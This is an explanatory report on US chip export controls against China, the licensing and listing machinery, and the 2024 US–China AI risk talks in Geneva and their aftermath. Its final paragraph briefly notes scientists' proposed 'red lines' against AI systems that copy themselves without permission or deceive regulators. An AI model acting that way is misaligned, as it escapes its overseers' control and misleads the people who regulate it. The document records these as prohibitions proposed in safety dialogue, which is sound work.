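# US–China technology controls and official talks on AI risk

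## What are the controls, and what counts as a security channel?

The United States has tightened its limits on China's access to advanced computer chips since 2018, and in October 2022 it extended them from a few named companies to the whole country. American officials have meanwhile asked Chinese officials to discuss the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). The two governments first met officially on the subject in Geneva in May 2024. They set up a dialogue in 2026 and agreed that September on an incident channel, a direct line for warnings about serious AI incidents.

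An export control is a legal rule that forbids sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad without a government licence. Technology denial is the wider policy of keeping a rival from obtaining a technology, through export controls, company blacklists, investment limits or refusal of access. In Washington, the officials who carry out denial include defence, intelligence and national security staff. A government would need many of the same people to talk to a rival about dangerous AI.

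### Chips and the machines that make them

GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes a chip as generally smaller than a postage stamp, with billions of components that store, move and process data. Most chips have little to do with AI. Training a large AI model means repeating simple arithmetic an enormous number of times. The chips best known for this are graphics processing units (GPUs), which do thousands of calculations at once, and the American company Nvidia designs the leading ones. A GPU sits idle if data reaches it too slowly, so AI developers use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor. Developers also wire thousands of GPUs together, so the speed of the links between chips matters too.

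Few factories can make such chips. They build each one in layers, laying down thin films, printing patterns on them with light (lithography) and etching away the surplus. Engineers label each generation of the process, or "node", in nanometres, with smaller numbers for more advanced chips. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. The Dutch government blocks their export to China. That should in principle rule out Chinese production at the two- and three-nanometre nodes, according to *Balancing the Ledger*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington.

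Export controls can deny a rival a technology only if it cannot buy that technology elsewhere. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, attributed the option of controlling chips to the fact that the United States and a few democratic allies were the only producers of advanced chips and of many of the inputs. American exports of chipmaking equipment to China, the trade at stake, rose from $1.4 billion in 2014 to $6.8 billion in 2021, then fell to $4.2 billion in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

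### From application to refusal

*AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) distinguishes three systems in American law that are easy to confuse. The Treasury runs sanctions, the State Department licenses weapons exports, and the Commerce Department licenses exports of "dual-use" goods, civilian products with military uses, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. AI chips fall under Commerce, where the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the rules. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use.

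*Part 750* of the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) export regulations sets out the steps. Once BIS has registered an application, it has nine days to approve it, return it, announce that it intends to refuse, or refer it to other departments. Defense, Energy and State may review any application. Each has 30 days to make a recommendation, must give legal grounds for a denial, and is treated as having no objection if it sends nothing. When the departments disagree, the chair of an interagency Operating Committee decides. A department that disagrees with the decision can appeal to a second committee, which decides by majority vote, then to a board under the Secretary of Commerce, and finally to the President. The whole process has a limit of 90 days, excluding time spent on such things as checks on the buyer. The regulation still names a fourth reviewer, the Arms Control and Disarmament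 Agency, which gave American arms control officials their own say over exports before it merged into the State Department in 1999.

If BIS intends to deny an application, it sends the applicant a notice with its reasons, as far as secrecy allows, and any changes that would make it reconsider. The applicant has 20 days to respond. The denial becomes final unless BIS says by the 45th day that it has changed its mind, and the applicant then has 45 days to appeal. In practice, reviews have taken longer than the regulation sets out. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* reports a March 2026 survey in which 56 percent of semiconductor and information technology companies said their average review time was more than 180 days.

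Whether BIS grants a license depends heavily on the review policy it has set for each class of goods. Under a "presumption of denial", BIS denies the license unless the applicant can overcome the presumption, and it clarified in 2023 that this leaves some room for approval. Under "case-by-case review", BIS starts without that presumption. Moving from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review can reopen a market without removing any item from the control list, as happened in January 2026 with chips in the class of Nvidia's H200, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*.

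### The chip rules of 2022, 2023 and 2024

The rules of 7 October 2022 covered both the chips and the means of making them. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), exporters now needed a licence to send China certain high-performance chips, computers containing them, or items for a Chinese supercomputer. They also needed one to supply any factory in China that worked beyond set technical levels:

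- logic chips, the kind that calculate, with advanced transistor designs at 16 or 14 nanometres or below
- working memory (DRAM) at 18 nanometres or below
- storage memory (NAND flash) with 128 layers or more

Licence applications for Chinese-owned factories faced a presumption of denial, while those for multinationals' factories in China were reviewed case by case. Americans could also no longer help such factories develop or produce chips without a licence.

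Nvidia's two leading AI chips, the A100 and H100, fell under the limits. But the 2022 test depended on the speed of a chip's links as well as its processing power, so Nvidia cut the link speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the modified chips to China as the A800 and H800. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model.

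The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed that gap on 17 October 2023. *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) describes a test that does not use link speed. A chip needed a licence if it exceeded either the old performance threshold or a new one for "performance density", which is processing power relative to chip area. The density limit makes it harder to avoid the rule by selling the same processing power as several smaller chips. For some chips just under the limits, exporters had to notify BIS, which then had 25 days to decide whether to require a licence.

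The same package covered purchases through foreign branches by requiring a licence to sell controlled chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the buyer was located. That requirement still stands, according to guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026).

The rules of 2 December 2024 mainly targeted China's ability to make its own advanced chips. They added controls on 24 types of chipmaking equipment, three types of software tool and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors*, 2024). Some of the newly controlled tools were "node-agnostic", meaning that factories use them for both older and advanced chips, so the rules also affect ordinary production.

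Controls on AI models themselves have been much rarer. In January 2025 BIS issued a worldwide licensing scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule, which also restricted exports of the "weights" of the most advanced closed American models. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. That May, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule.

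### Goods made outside the United States

Many of these chips and machines come from Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. The foreign direct product rule brings them under American law. An item made abroad with certain American technology, software or equipment can need a licence from BIS even if it never enters the United States. In 2020 BIS used the rule to cut off Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, from foreign chipmakers. It extended the rule to advanced computing and supercomputers in 2022 and to chipmaking equipment in 2024.

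The 2024 version of the rule applies when a supplier knows that the equipment is going to China or that certain blacklisted companies are involved. It can cover specified foreign machines that contain any American chip. Countries that align their own controls with Washington's are exempt, so the rule puts pressure on allies as well as restricting sales to China. According to CSIS, for example, BIS asserted authority over ASML's equipment until the Dutch government introduced comparable controls.

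### The lists and the investment limits

The Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign organisations to which exporters may not send controlled items without a licence. An organisation can be listed if it is involved, or poses a risk of being involved, in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy. BIS publishes the list, but a committee of the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments approves every addition and removal. CSIS counted an average of 10 additions of Chinese companies a year from 2014 to 2018 and 50 a year from 2019 to 2022, then 154 in 2023 and 264 in 2024. Many of the later additions concerned evasion of controls on Russia and were unrelated to AI.

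A company can also be put on the Entity List because of what its government does. BIS inspects foreign buyers to check that they use goods as promised. In China it needs official cooperation to do so, which means that enforcing the controls requires some working contact between the two governments. Under the policy of October 2022, if an inspection has not taken place within 60 days, BIS moves to put the company on a preliminary "Unverified List". After another 60 days of obstruction, BIS can start moving the company to the Entity List.

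BIS lists companies by name, which makes the restrictions easy to avoid. Huawei sold its Honor business to a Chinese government consortium in November 2020, reportedly with some of its research teams. BIS never listed Honor, which went back to buying from American firms.

The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies limits what the Pentagon may buy but does not forbid exports. The Department of Defense (2026), which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, publishes it at least once a year under Section 1260H of the defence authorisation act for 2021. The list covers companies owned by, controlled by or affiliated with Chinese military or security bodies, as well as contributors to "military-civil fusion", the Chinese policy of putting commercial technology to military use. At first, listing mainly damaged companies' reputations, but Congress has since added penalties. WilmerHale's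 *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026) sets these out. Since 30 June 2026 the Pentagon may not sign contracts with listed companies, and from June 2027 it may not buy goods or services that include theirs, with an exception for components. The June 2026 update added 65 names, including Alibaba and Baidu, both major developers of AI models.

Limits on outbound investment restrict the flow of money and the expertise that comes with it. They prohibit some American investments in Chinese chips, quantum computing and AI, and require investors to notify the government of others. The Treasury's Office of Global Transactions runs the programme, as ExecutiveGov's *Treasury Dept Finalizes Outbound Investment Security Program* reports, and the rules took effect in January 2025. They began as an executive order. Congress has since written them into law in the COINS Act, and the Treasury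 has until 13 March 2027 to write new regulations, according to Steptoe's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Outbound Investment Rules*. The existing regulations apply until then.

### China's instruments

China adopted an Export Control Law in 2020. CSIS describes it as modelled heavily on the American system, with lists of controlled items and restricted organisations. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) runs the controls on dual-use goods, and the law also gives export control duties to departments of the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces. Article 48 allows China to take reciprocal measures against countries that abuse export controls in ways that harm it.

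China controls exports of raw materials, unlike the US controls on designs and machines. Starting in 2023, it introduced export licensing for gallium, germanium, graphite, tungsten and tellurium, and in April 2025 it added several rare earths, which are metals used in magnets and electronics. Officials can slow the trade by processing licence applications slowly. The rare earth licensing applied to exports to every country, and shipments slowed immediately.

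MOFCOM also keeps an unreliable entity list, which it created in September 2020. The list lets MOFCOM bar a foreign company from trading with China or investing there if the ministry finds that the company has harmed China's sovereignty, security or development interests, or has cut off Chinese firms without commercial reason. The similarly named American Entity List instead restricts what others may sell to a listed company. The first companies on the Chinese list, in February 2023, were Lockheed Martin and a Raytheon subsidiary, over arms sales to Taiwan.

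Other Chinese ministries can also impose restrictions. After the Pentagon updated its 1260H list in June 2026, the Ministry of Finance barred Chinese government bodies from buying products from 46 American companies but exempted American-invested firms established in China, according to Geopolitechs' *Beijing's Calibrated Response to the 1260H Designations* (2026).

### What each government says the controls are for

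The United States has given military reasons for the controls from the start. In 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified the chip rules by saying that China uses such technology to build advanced weapons (including weapons of mass destruction), speed up military planning and decisions, and commit human rights abuses. In 2024 BIS said it aimed to slow China's development of advanced AI that could change warfare, and to impair the growth of a Chinese chip industry able to do without foreign suppliers. Officials called the approach "small yard, high fence", meaning strict protection for a narrow set of technologies. According to the Congressional Research Service, the controls also aim to keep the American lead in chips and AI, a goal the announcements stated less plainly.

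According to CSIS, Beijing regards the chip controls as economic coercion meant to hold back China's technological rise, with no imminent military threat to justify them. In June 2026, China's Foreign Ministry criticized the Pentagon list in similar terms, accusing Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security" and drawing up discriminatory lists to go after Chinese businesses.

Both governments describe the controls as an attempt to slow Chinese AI and chipmaking, but they disagree about whether a commercial company's AI is a military matter. If it is, the controls are an ordinary security decision, and a discussion of AI accidents can leave them aside. Otherwise, they are a hostile act against a civilian industry, and a discussion of AI that omits them ignores China's main grievance.

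### Four kinds of contact

US and Chinese officials and scholars meet in many settings. The type of meeting depends on who runs it and with what authority, not on its subject. A conversation about AI in weapons, for example, is diplomatic contact if diplomats lead it.

| Kind of contact | Who runs it in the United States | Who runs it in China |
|---|---|---|
| Security | National Security Council staff, Department of Defense, intelligence agencies | Central Military Commission, Ministry of National Defense, Ministry of State Security |
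| Diplomatic | State Department | Ministry of Foreign Affairs |
| Economic | Treasury, Commerce Department, US Trade Representative | MOFCOM, Ministry of Finance, the vice-premier in charge of the economy |
| Track 2 | Universities, think tanks, former officials | Universities, research institutes, former officials |

A security channel is official contact run by defence, intelligence or national security officials, such as the telephone lines between the two militaries. Track 2 means talks between scholars and former officials who do not speak for their governments, such as the meetings on AI and security that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University began in 2019. Some contacts can fit more than one row. President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, dealt with Wang Yi, who ran the Communist Party's foreign affairs office and was also foreign minister from July 2023.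 This was a security channel on the American side but closer to diplomacy on the Chinese side.

What a delegation can do depends on who leads it. Diplomats can state positions and negotiate texts, but they don't operate military AI systems and can't promise much about them without the defence ministry's support. Defence and intelligence officials know more about these systems but have more reason to keep that knowledge secret. Finance and trade officials can offer things the other side wants, but the economic channel already handles tariffs, minerals and chips. Adding AI risk to it invites linkage, where progress on one issue depends on concessions on another. Governments that prefer compartmentalisation, which means keeping cooperation on one issue separate from disputes on others, therefore have a reason to discuss AI risk in a different channel.

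American officials would find it hard to refer complaints about export controls to a separate part of government, because security agencies help write and run the controls. The export control statute, in govinfo's *Administration of export controls*, directs the President to rely on the secretaries of Commerce, Defense, State and Energy and on the Director of National Intelligence. The Defense Department reviews licences, votes on the Entity List and keeps a list of its own. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule on remote access, the use of chips in a data centre abroad over a network. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credited the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council, so an American from the Council who hears a complaint about chips may be sitting next to the person who drafted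 the rule. China's arrangement is a little more divided. MOFCOM, rather than the Foreign Ministry, runs most of the controls, so a Chinese diplomat who hears a complaint about rare earths can point to another ministry.

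## What happened when China raised the controls at Geneva in 2024?

Chinese officials asked for looser export controls before the two governments held any official talks on AI risk. When Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo visited Beijing in August 2023, they asked her to reduce the controls on technology with possible military uses. They also wanted President Biden to withdraw an order limiting American investment in some Chinese companies. Raimondo refused, saying that the United States does not negotiate on national security (Fortune, 2023). The two governments did agree to exchange information about the controls, which Washington hoped would improve compliance.

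### From Woodside to Geneva

On 15 November 2023, at Woodside, near San Francisco, Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed to hold AI talks. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023), they affirmed the need for talks between their governments to address the risks of advanced AI systems and improve AI safety. Biden also repeated that he would keep acting to prevent advanced American technology from being used against American security. The leaders included "export control enforcement" among the subjects for regular consultation between officials. So China already had another place to discuss how the controls worked, though probably not whether to lift them.

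Neither side explained what form the AI talks would take. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), a Washington think tank, called the agreement modest and found the Chinese version vaguer, listing AI alongside subjects such as counter-narcotics. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, raised the matter with Wang Yi in Bangkok in January 2024. The South China Morning Post's *China-US talks in Bangkok yield ‘useful’ discussions on Taiwan, other issues* reported that an American official then expected the dialogue to start within a few months.

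By May the two governments were describing the meeting's agenda differently. American officials told reporters that they had limited the talks to risk and safety, with an emphasis on advanced systems. They wanted an exchange of views and no particular deliverables, according to Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024). In a Reuters report carried by CNBC Africa, *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*, one official also ruled out technical collaboration and joint frontier research, and said that American technology protection policies were "not up for negotiation".

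The Chinese Foreign Ministry announced a broader agenda, which it said both sides had agreed on. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), the agenda covered the technological risks of AI, global governance and "other issues of respective concern". The White House announcement had no open-ended item like the last one. Under the Chinese version, China's delegation could raise the controls without departing from the agenda.

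### What the two governments reported

The meeting took place on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, the National Security Council's senior director for technology and national security, led the American side with Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology. Officials from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department came with them. Yang Tao, who headed the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. His delegation drew on five other bodies:

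- the Ministry of Science and Technology
- the National Development and Reform Commission, which does economic planning
- the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator
- the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology
- the Communist Party's central foreign affairs office

The two governments' lists of attendees match, and neither includes a defence ministry or an intelligence agency. The US Commerce Department attended, but MOFCOM, its Chinese counterpart on export controls, did not.

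There was no joint statement. Each government published its own the next day.

| | American statement | Chinese statement |
|---|---|---|
| Tone of the talks | Candid and constructive | In-depth, professional and constructive |
| AI risk | AI systems must be safe, secure and trustworthy | AI should be beneficial, safe and fair, and it brings both opportunities and risks |
| International rules | Keep building global consensus | The United Nations should lead, with a widely accepted framework and standards |
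| Complaint | Misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" | US "restrictions and pressure" on China in AI |
| Future contact | Keep lines of communication open | Carry out what the leaders agreed in San Francisco |

In its statement, each government reported its own complaint and left out the other's. The White House did not explain what it meant by misuse. Neither government reported an agreement or a date for another meeting. Neither named a specific danger, such as losing control of an AI system or using one to build a biological weapon, and neither mentioned military AI or nuclear weapons.

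The Foreign Ministry posted its statement on WeChat, and the newsletter Geopolitechs reproduced it in Chinese with a translation. The statement does not mention chips, export controls, the Commerce Department or any company. Geopolitechs translates the disputed phrase, 限制打压, as "restrictions and pressure". *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024), in the state-run Global Times, uses the harsher "restrictions and suppression".

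Most readers took China's objection to "restrictions" in AI to mean the chip controls. RSIS, a Singapore research institute, wrote in *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024) that it clearly referred to the Commerce Department's export controls. *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) connected it to both the chip rules and Biden's investment order. That reading is fair, but the wording is broad enough to cover other American measures. In January 2024 the Commerce Department had proposed that cloud companies identify their foreign customers, which critics saw as a first step towards controls on cloud computing, according to the think tank ICAS (2024). In the weeks before Geneva, Reuters had also reported preliminary American plans to restrict exports of the most advanced AI models.

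### What people said about it later

The evidence that China raised chips in particular comes from less official accounts. A month after the meeting, China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) reported that the Chinese delegates had tried to reverse the tightening American limits on technology transfer and proposed joint AI research projects. American officials had publicly refused both before the meeting.

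Four attendees told the Los Angeles Times two years later that the Chinese side had treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). They also described a large American delegation whose high hopes were not met. That is a little hard to reconcile with the briefing at which officials said they wanted no deliverables, unless the delegation was hoping for a better conversation.

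Chris McGuire, who led US–China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council, gives the bluntest account. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he writes that Washington sent leading technical experts to set out the greatest shared risks, and Beijing sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. He takes this as evidence that China uses safety talks to seek technology, and argues for tighter controls.

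The published delegation list supports only part of this. Yang was a diplomat, and the Party office deals with foreign affairs, but the delegation also included people from the four Chinese bodies that deal with science, planning, the internet and industry. Neither government named these people, so the list doesn't show how much they knew about AI. The American experts were not named either, and the two officials whom Washington did name were policy officials like Yang.

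Writing for the Brookings Institution in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026), Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander also blame the mismatch. They say that China sent political and foreign policy officials to meet American technical experts, so the discussion drifted into politics and trade. They add that the meeting "focused on AI military applications", but the official record does not support this. The Americans announced talks on the risks of advanced AI in general, the Chinese announced talks on technological risks and global governance, and neither side sent its defence ministry. Military uses may still have come up as one American concern among several. Before the meeting, an American official complained about China's rapid deployment of AI in its civilian, military and security sectors, and said the talks were a chance to tell Beijing so directly.

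Chinese commentators blamed American competition policy. Li Haidong of China Foreign Affairs University told Global Times that the United States tends to "weaponize" AI to keep its lead and hold China back. Lü Xiang of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences saw the American briefings before the meeting as a sign that the hardliners in Washington would not change. Both spoke to the state newspaper the day after the talks, and they were giving opinions on American policy, not firsthand accounts of the meeting.

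An analyst writing in Geopolitechs soon after the meeting concluded that Beijing saw the dialogue mainly as part of its relations with Washington, as it did talks on climate change, with AI safety in second place. The Foreign Ministry had put its America department in charge, although its arms control department handles negotiations on global AI governance. The article described a similar gap among experts outside government. Americans kept asking whether China took catastrophic risks seriously, while most of the Chinese were more concerned about their country's right to develop AI and how far the controls would go. Some Chinese experts also thought that their country was already ahead on regulation, and had little faith in an American system that relied on voluntary promises from companies.

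Later American accounts agree fairly well with this. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, writes that one side expected a detailed discussion of extreme risks and the other expected to discuss lifting export controls. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, gives the meeting slightly more credit, writing that it produced no significant results but that the two sides did identify areas of risk that needed more work. Sullivan spoke to Xi and Wang about AI, but neither government's account places him in the Geneva delegation.

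### The second round that never took place

The Americans wanted to continue the talks. In June 2024 Nathaniel Fick, the US ambassador for cyberspace and digital policy, suggested that the two governments could exchange information on how they align advanced AI systems with human values. Sullivan met Wang in China on 27 and 28 August, and the two governments again published different accounts.

In the Chinese account, translated in Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*, Wang told the United States to stop suppressing China's economy and technology, and the two sides agreed to arrange a second round of the AI dialogue. According to another official Chinese report, in China Daily, the second round would take place "at an appropriate time". The White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting* (2024) mentions only progress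 and next steps on AI safety and risk.

Sullivan told reporters in Beijing that the talks had covered work towards another round. He also described a "vigorous give-and-take" over technology restrictions that ended without agreement on some points, according to the White House's *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan in Press Conference* (2024). So the Chinese government, which objected to the controls, committed more clearly in public to meeting again than the US did.

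The two governments held no second round under Biden. In September 2026, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University still dated the last official AI dialogue to May 2024 in *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* ("China and the US should jointly advance AI safety"; Xiao, 2026). Neither government appears to have publicly explained why there were no further talks.

Timing probably explains some of it. Wang and Sullivan had about ten weeks before the American presidential election, and an outgoing government has little to offer in a long-term dialogue. Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the talks but found it more laissez-faire about AI and not very interested. The new team's lack of interest explains what happened in 2025 better than what happened in the autumn of 2024.

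China may have held the meeting back in protest at the controls, but there is no direct evidence for this. Beijing was still open to other contact. The August agreement had also promised a call between regional military commanders, and by November the two presidents were welcoming the return of contacts at that level.

### The nuclear statement of November 2024

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. They affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). They also stressed the need to develop military AI prudently and responsibly. The Chinese government's summary made the same point about nuclear weapons, according to a Reuters report in Dawn. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities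 for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) ranks the statement as the most significant advance from talks with otherwise modest results.

The sentence took a long time to negotiate, although few people would argue for letting an AI launch nuclear weapons. The United States had made its own commitment in 2022, and in May 2024 an American official publicly urged China to match it. In The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026), Sullivan said it took another year after Biden and Xi met at Woodside to persuade Beijing, correcting the interviewer's assumption that the two leaders had settled the point there. Sullivan's own article gives two reasons for the delay. Chinese officials are suspicious of American proposals to reduce risk, and agreeing would mean breaking with Russia, which had opposed similar language in international bodies.

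Sullivan does not mention the export controls as an obstacle, though as one of their main architects he has some reason not to. The sequence of events also suggests that they were not an obstacle. The chip rules of 2022 and 2023 were in force when the leaders met in Lima, and Xi complained about them there. Sullivan told reporters that Xi had raised the controls in his opening remarks and that Biden had defended them (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). Sixteen days after the meeting, BIS issued the December rules on chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory.

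China therefore agreed to a statement about AI risk while the controls were in force and its president was objecting to them. This rules out the claim that the controls blocked all agreement. Both countries had also signed the Bletchley Declaration at the British AI safety summit in November 2023, and in 2024 each co-sponsored the other's UN resolution on AI.

The Lima statement doesn't show that under the same conditions China would accept a commitment that put it at a disadvantage. The sentence doesn't define human control or provide for any check on either side. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that it was not a formal agreement and that neither government's restraint depended on the other's. Each had its own reasons for keeping humans in charge, and they negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. McGuire doubts that both countries would willingly keep AI out of any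 other military capability. A limit on training powerful models would be quite different for China because it would affect its chances of catching up.

The December rules came too late to have influenced the statement, but they show that the Biden administration did not hold back new controls to protect the opening it had just made. It is unknown whether Xi would have agreed to the same words in mid-December.

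### Why did Geneva produce so little?

American officials said beforehand that they wanted no deliverables, and the talks produced none. Nobody had tried to write an agreement, so it makes little sense to blame the controls or the delegations for the lack of one. But we do need to explain why even the conversation disappointed the Americans who took part, and why it did not lead to a second one.

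The controls explain some of the disappointment. Discussing them took up time that the Americans had meant for technical risks, and could not lead to any agreement because the American position was fixed in advance. China complained about the controls but did not link them to the talks by refusing to meet until Washington eased them. It came to Geneva with the 2023 rules in force, presented its views on risk, and three months later agreed in principle to another round. Singer says that a trade of "chips for safety" was rejected in 2024, but not who proposed it or how seriously. Since Washington offered no relief, the episode can't show what China would have given in return.

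The make-up of the delegations is a weaker explanation. More technical staff on the Chinese side might well have improved the discussion of how to test AI models, but they would not have removed China's grievance over the controls and could not have settled it. It is also unclear whether China ever agreed to send technical people. After Geneva, the White House said the two presidents had wanted to bring together "government experts", but its account of Woodside at the time mentioned only government talks. Beijing chose the head of its America department because of what it thought the meeting was for, so the difference in aims largely explains the choice of people.

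That difference is the best supported by evidence. It was visible in the two agendas before the meeting, a Chinese analyst described it within days, and several Americans described it two years later. Sullivan believes Xi and Wang accepted the need for cooperation but felt much less urgency than Washington. He thinks they found the American talk of extreme risks abstract because China cared more about using AI across its economy than about building artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do any intellectual task a person can.

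Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts China's claims to have little interest in AGI and little knowledge of its risks. He notes that the heads of Chinese laboratories complain openly about a shortage of computing power. If Remler is right, the controls had more to do with China's aims than the official statements suggest. Sullivan says that Chinese officials naturally see a trap in any American proposal to limit a capability. A country short of chips has an extra reason to suspect that limits on the most advanced AI are meant to keep it behind.

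## Do sanctions and company listings keep the right people out of the room?

A delegation can also lack the right people because one government has penalised them. The clearest case involved a Chinese defence minister and had nothing to do with AI.

### Li Shangfu

In 2018 General Li Shangfu headed the Equipment Development Department, which buys weapons for China's armed forces. It had bought ten Su-35 fighter aircraft from Russia in 2017 and S-400 anti-aircraft missile equipment in 2018. A 2017 American law penalises anyone who does significant business with Russia's arms industry. Associated Press (2018) described the law as a way to punish Vladimir Putin's government for interfering in American elections, among other things. So the law was aimed mainly at Russia, and the United States sanctioned Li because of his job. The State Department's *Notice of Department of State Sanctions Actions*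 (2018) treats him as the Chinese department's "principal executive officer".

The Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, put Li on its list of Specially Designated Nationals (SDNs), the strictest of the American blacklists. OFAC's *Specially Designated Nationals List Update* (2018) froze any property he had in the United States, cut him off from American banking and currency transactions, and applied a provision that bars corporate officers from entering the country. The entry did not forbid American officials to talk to him.

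China made Li defence minister in March 2023. In early May the Pentagon proposed that he meet the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, at the Shangri-La Dialogue, a security conference held in Singapore each June. President Biden then suggested that an end to the sanctions was "under negotiation right now". The State Department corrected him the following Monday, according to VOA's *State Department Clarifies*, and said that the sanctions did not prevent official meetings. On the same day a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, said the United States should lift the sanctions immediately and create the conditions for dialogue.

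Beijing turned down the invitation on 29 May, the Pentagon said in a statement carried by The National's *China snub to US as it declines defence chief meeting* (2023). Lieutenant General He Lei, a member of Li's delegation, said the Chinese military had "formally rejected" the request, and that he thought it had never used that word with Washington before. The sanctions were one of the key reasons, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese, US defence chiefs are in Singapore for Shangri-La Dialogue*. DW's *US defense chief slams China over rejected military talks* (2023) reported that Austin and Li shook hands and spoke briefly at the opening dinner but held no formal meeting.

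China's objection was about status more than law. Its defence ministry said that dialogue could not go on "without principle and bottom line" but did not say what those were. *US 'creates obstacles' for military exchanges* (Jiang, 2023) quotes Zuo Xiying of Renmin University, who thought the phrase could refer to the sanctions and said that asking for talks with a minister while sanctioning him broke diplomatic protocol. The United States replied that the sanctions were about arms purchases and that the two militaries needed to talk whoever the minister was. In July Li received Henry Kissinger, the 100-year-old former secretary of state. A State Department spokesman told reporters that such a meeting did not violate the sanctions and that Austin could meet Li too (UPI, 2023). Geo News' *After repeated US diplomatic duds, Henry Kissinger steals show in China* reported that the White House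 called it "unfortunate" that a private citizen could see the minister when the government could not.

It is harder to say whether the meeting would have taken place without the sanctions. One analyst in the South China Morning Post's *Are US sanctions on China’s new defence chief the real barrier* blamed "political sensitivities" instead. That view is worth taking seriously. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, Beijing refused a telephone call between Austin and Li's predecessor, Wei Fenghe, who was not under American sanctions. Zuo's list of what Washington should change included arms sales to Taiwan and limits on Chinese technology as well as the sanctions.

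Defence contact resumed without a change in American policy. Li disappeared from public view in late August 2023, and China dismissed him on 24 October. Two days later, the Associated Press's *China and U.S. appear to restart military talks* (2023) cited Chinese reports that a Pentagon official would attend a defence forum in China. Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside in November to restore military contact, and senior officers spoke in December. Li's successor, Dong Jun, who was not under sanctions, spoke to Austin by video in April 2024 and met him in Singapore at the end of May.

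That sequence fits the Chinese explanation, since the meetings resumed once China had a minister whom Washington had not sanctioned. But the two presidents had repaired relations in the meantime, and either change could have been enough to restart the meetings. In November 2024 Beijing refused another meeting between Austin and Dong, this time over arms sales to Taiwan. Beijing openly gave sanctions as one reason for refusing the meeting with Austin when Li was minister, but the case doesn't show that they were the deciding reason.

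China has faced the same problem as the government that imposed the sanctions. It sanctioned Marco Rubio in 2020, when he was a senator. After he became secretary of state, Beijing did not announce that it had lifted the sanctions, but its foreign minister, Wang Yi, met him in Kuala Lumpur in July 2025. A government that wants a meeting can evidently overlook its own sanctions. Overlooking the other side's is politically harder, because it can look like accepting the penalty.

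### Two AI bodies on the Entity List

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS put Zhipu on the Entity List. Zhipu is a Beijing company that develops large language models and now uses the name Z.ai abroad. BIS said Zhipu advanced China's military modernisation by developing and integrating advanced AI research. In March 2025 the Trump administration added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a non-profit research institute, in a group of listings on large AI models and advanced chips for defence purposes. Zhipu and BAAI both said the decisions had no factual basis.

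Both had also done more on AI safety than most Chinese organisations. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, Zhipu signed the companies' pledges, although China did not join the governments' statement (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025, *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*). Companies that signed promised to set limits on severe risk and not to develop or release a model they could not keep within those limits. In March 2024, BAAI helped host the Beijing meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of Track 2 talks between Chinese and Western scientists. The scientists there proposed "red lines" for AI, including ones against systems that copy themselves without permission or deceive regulators.

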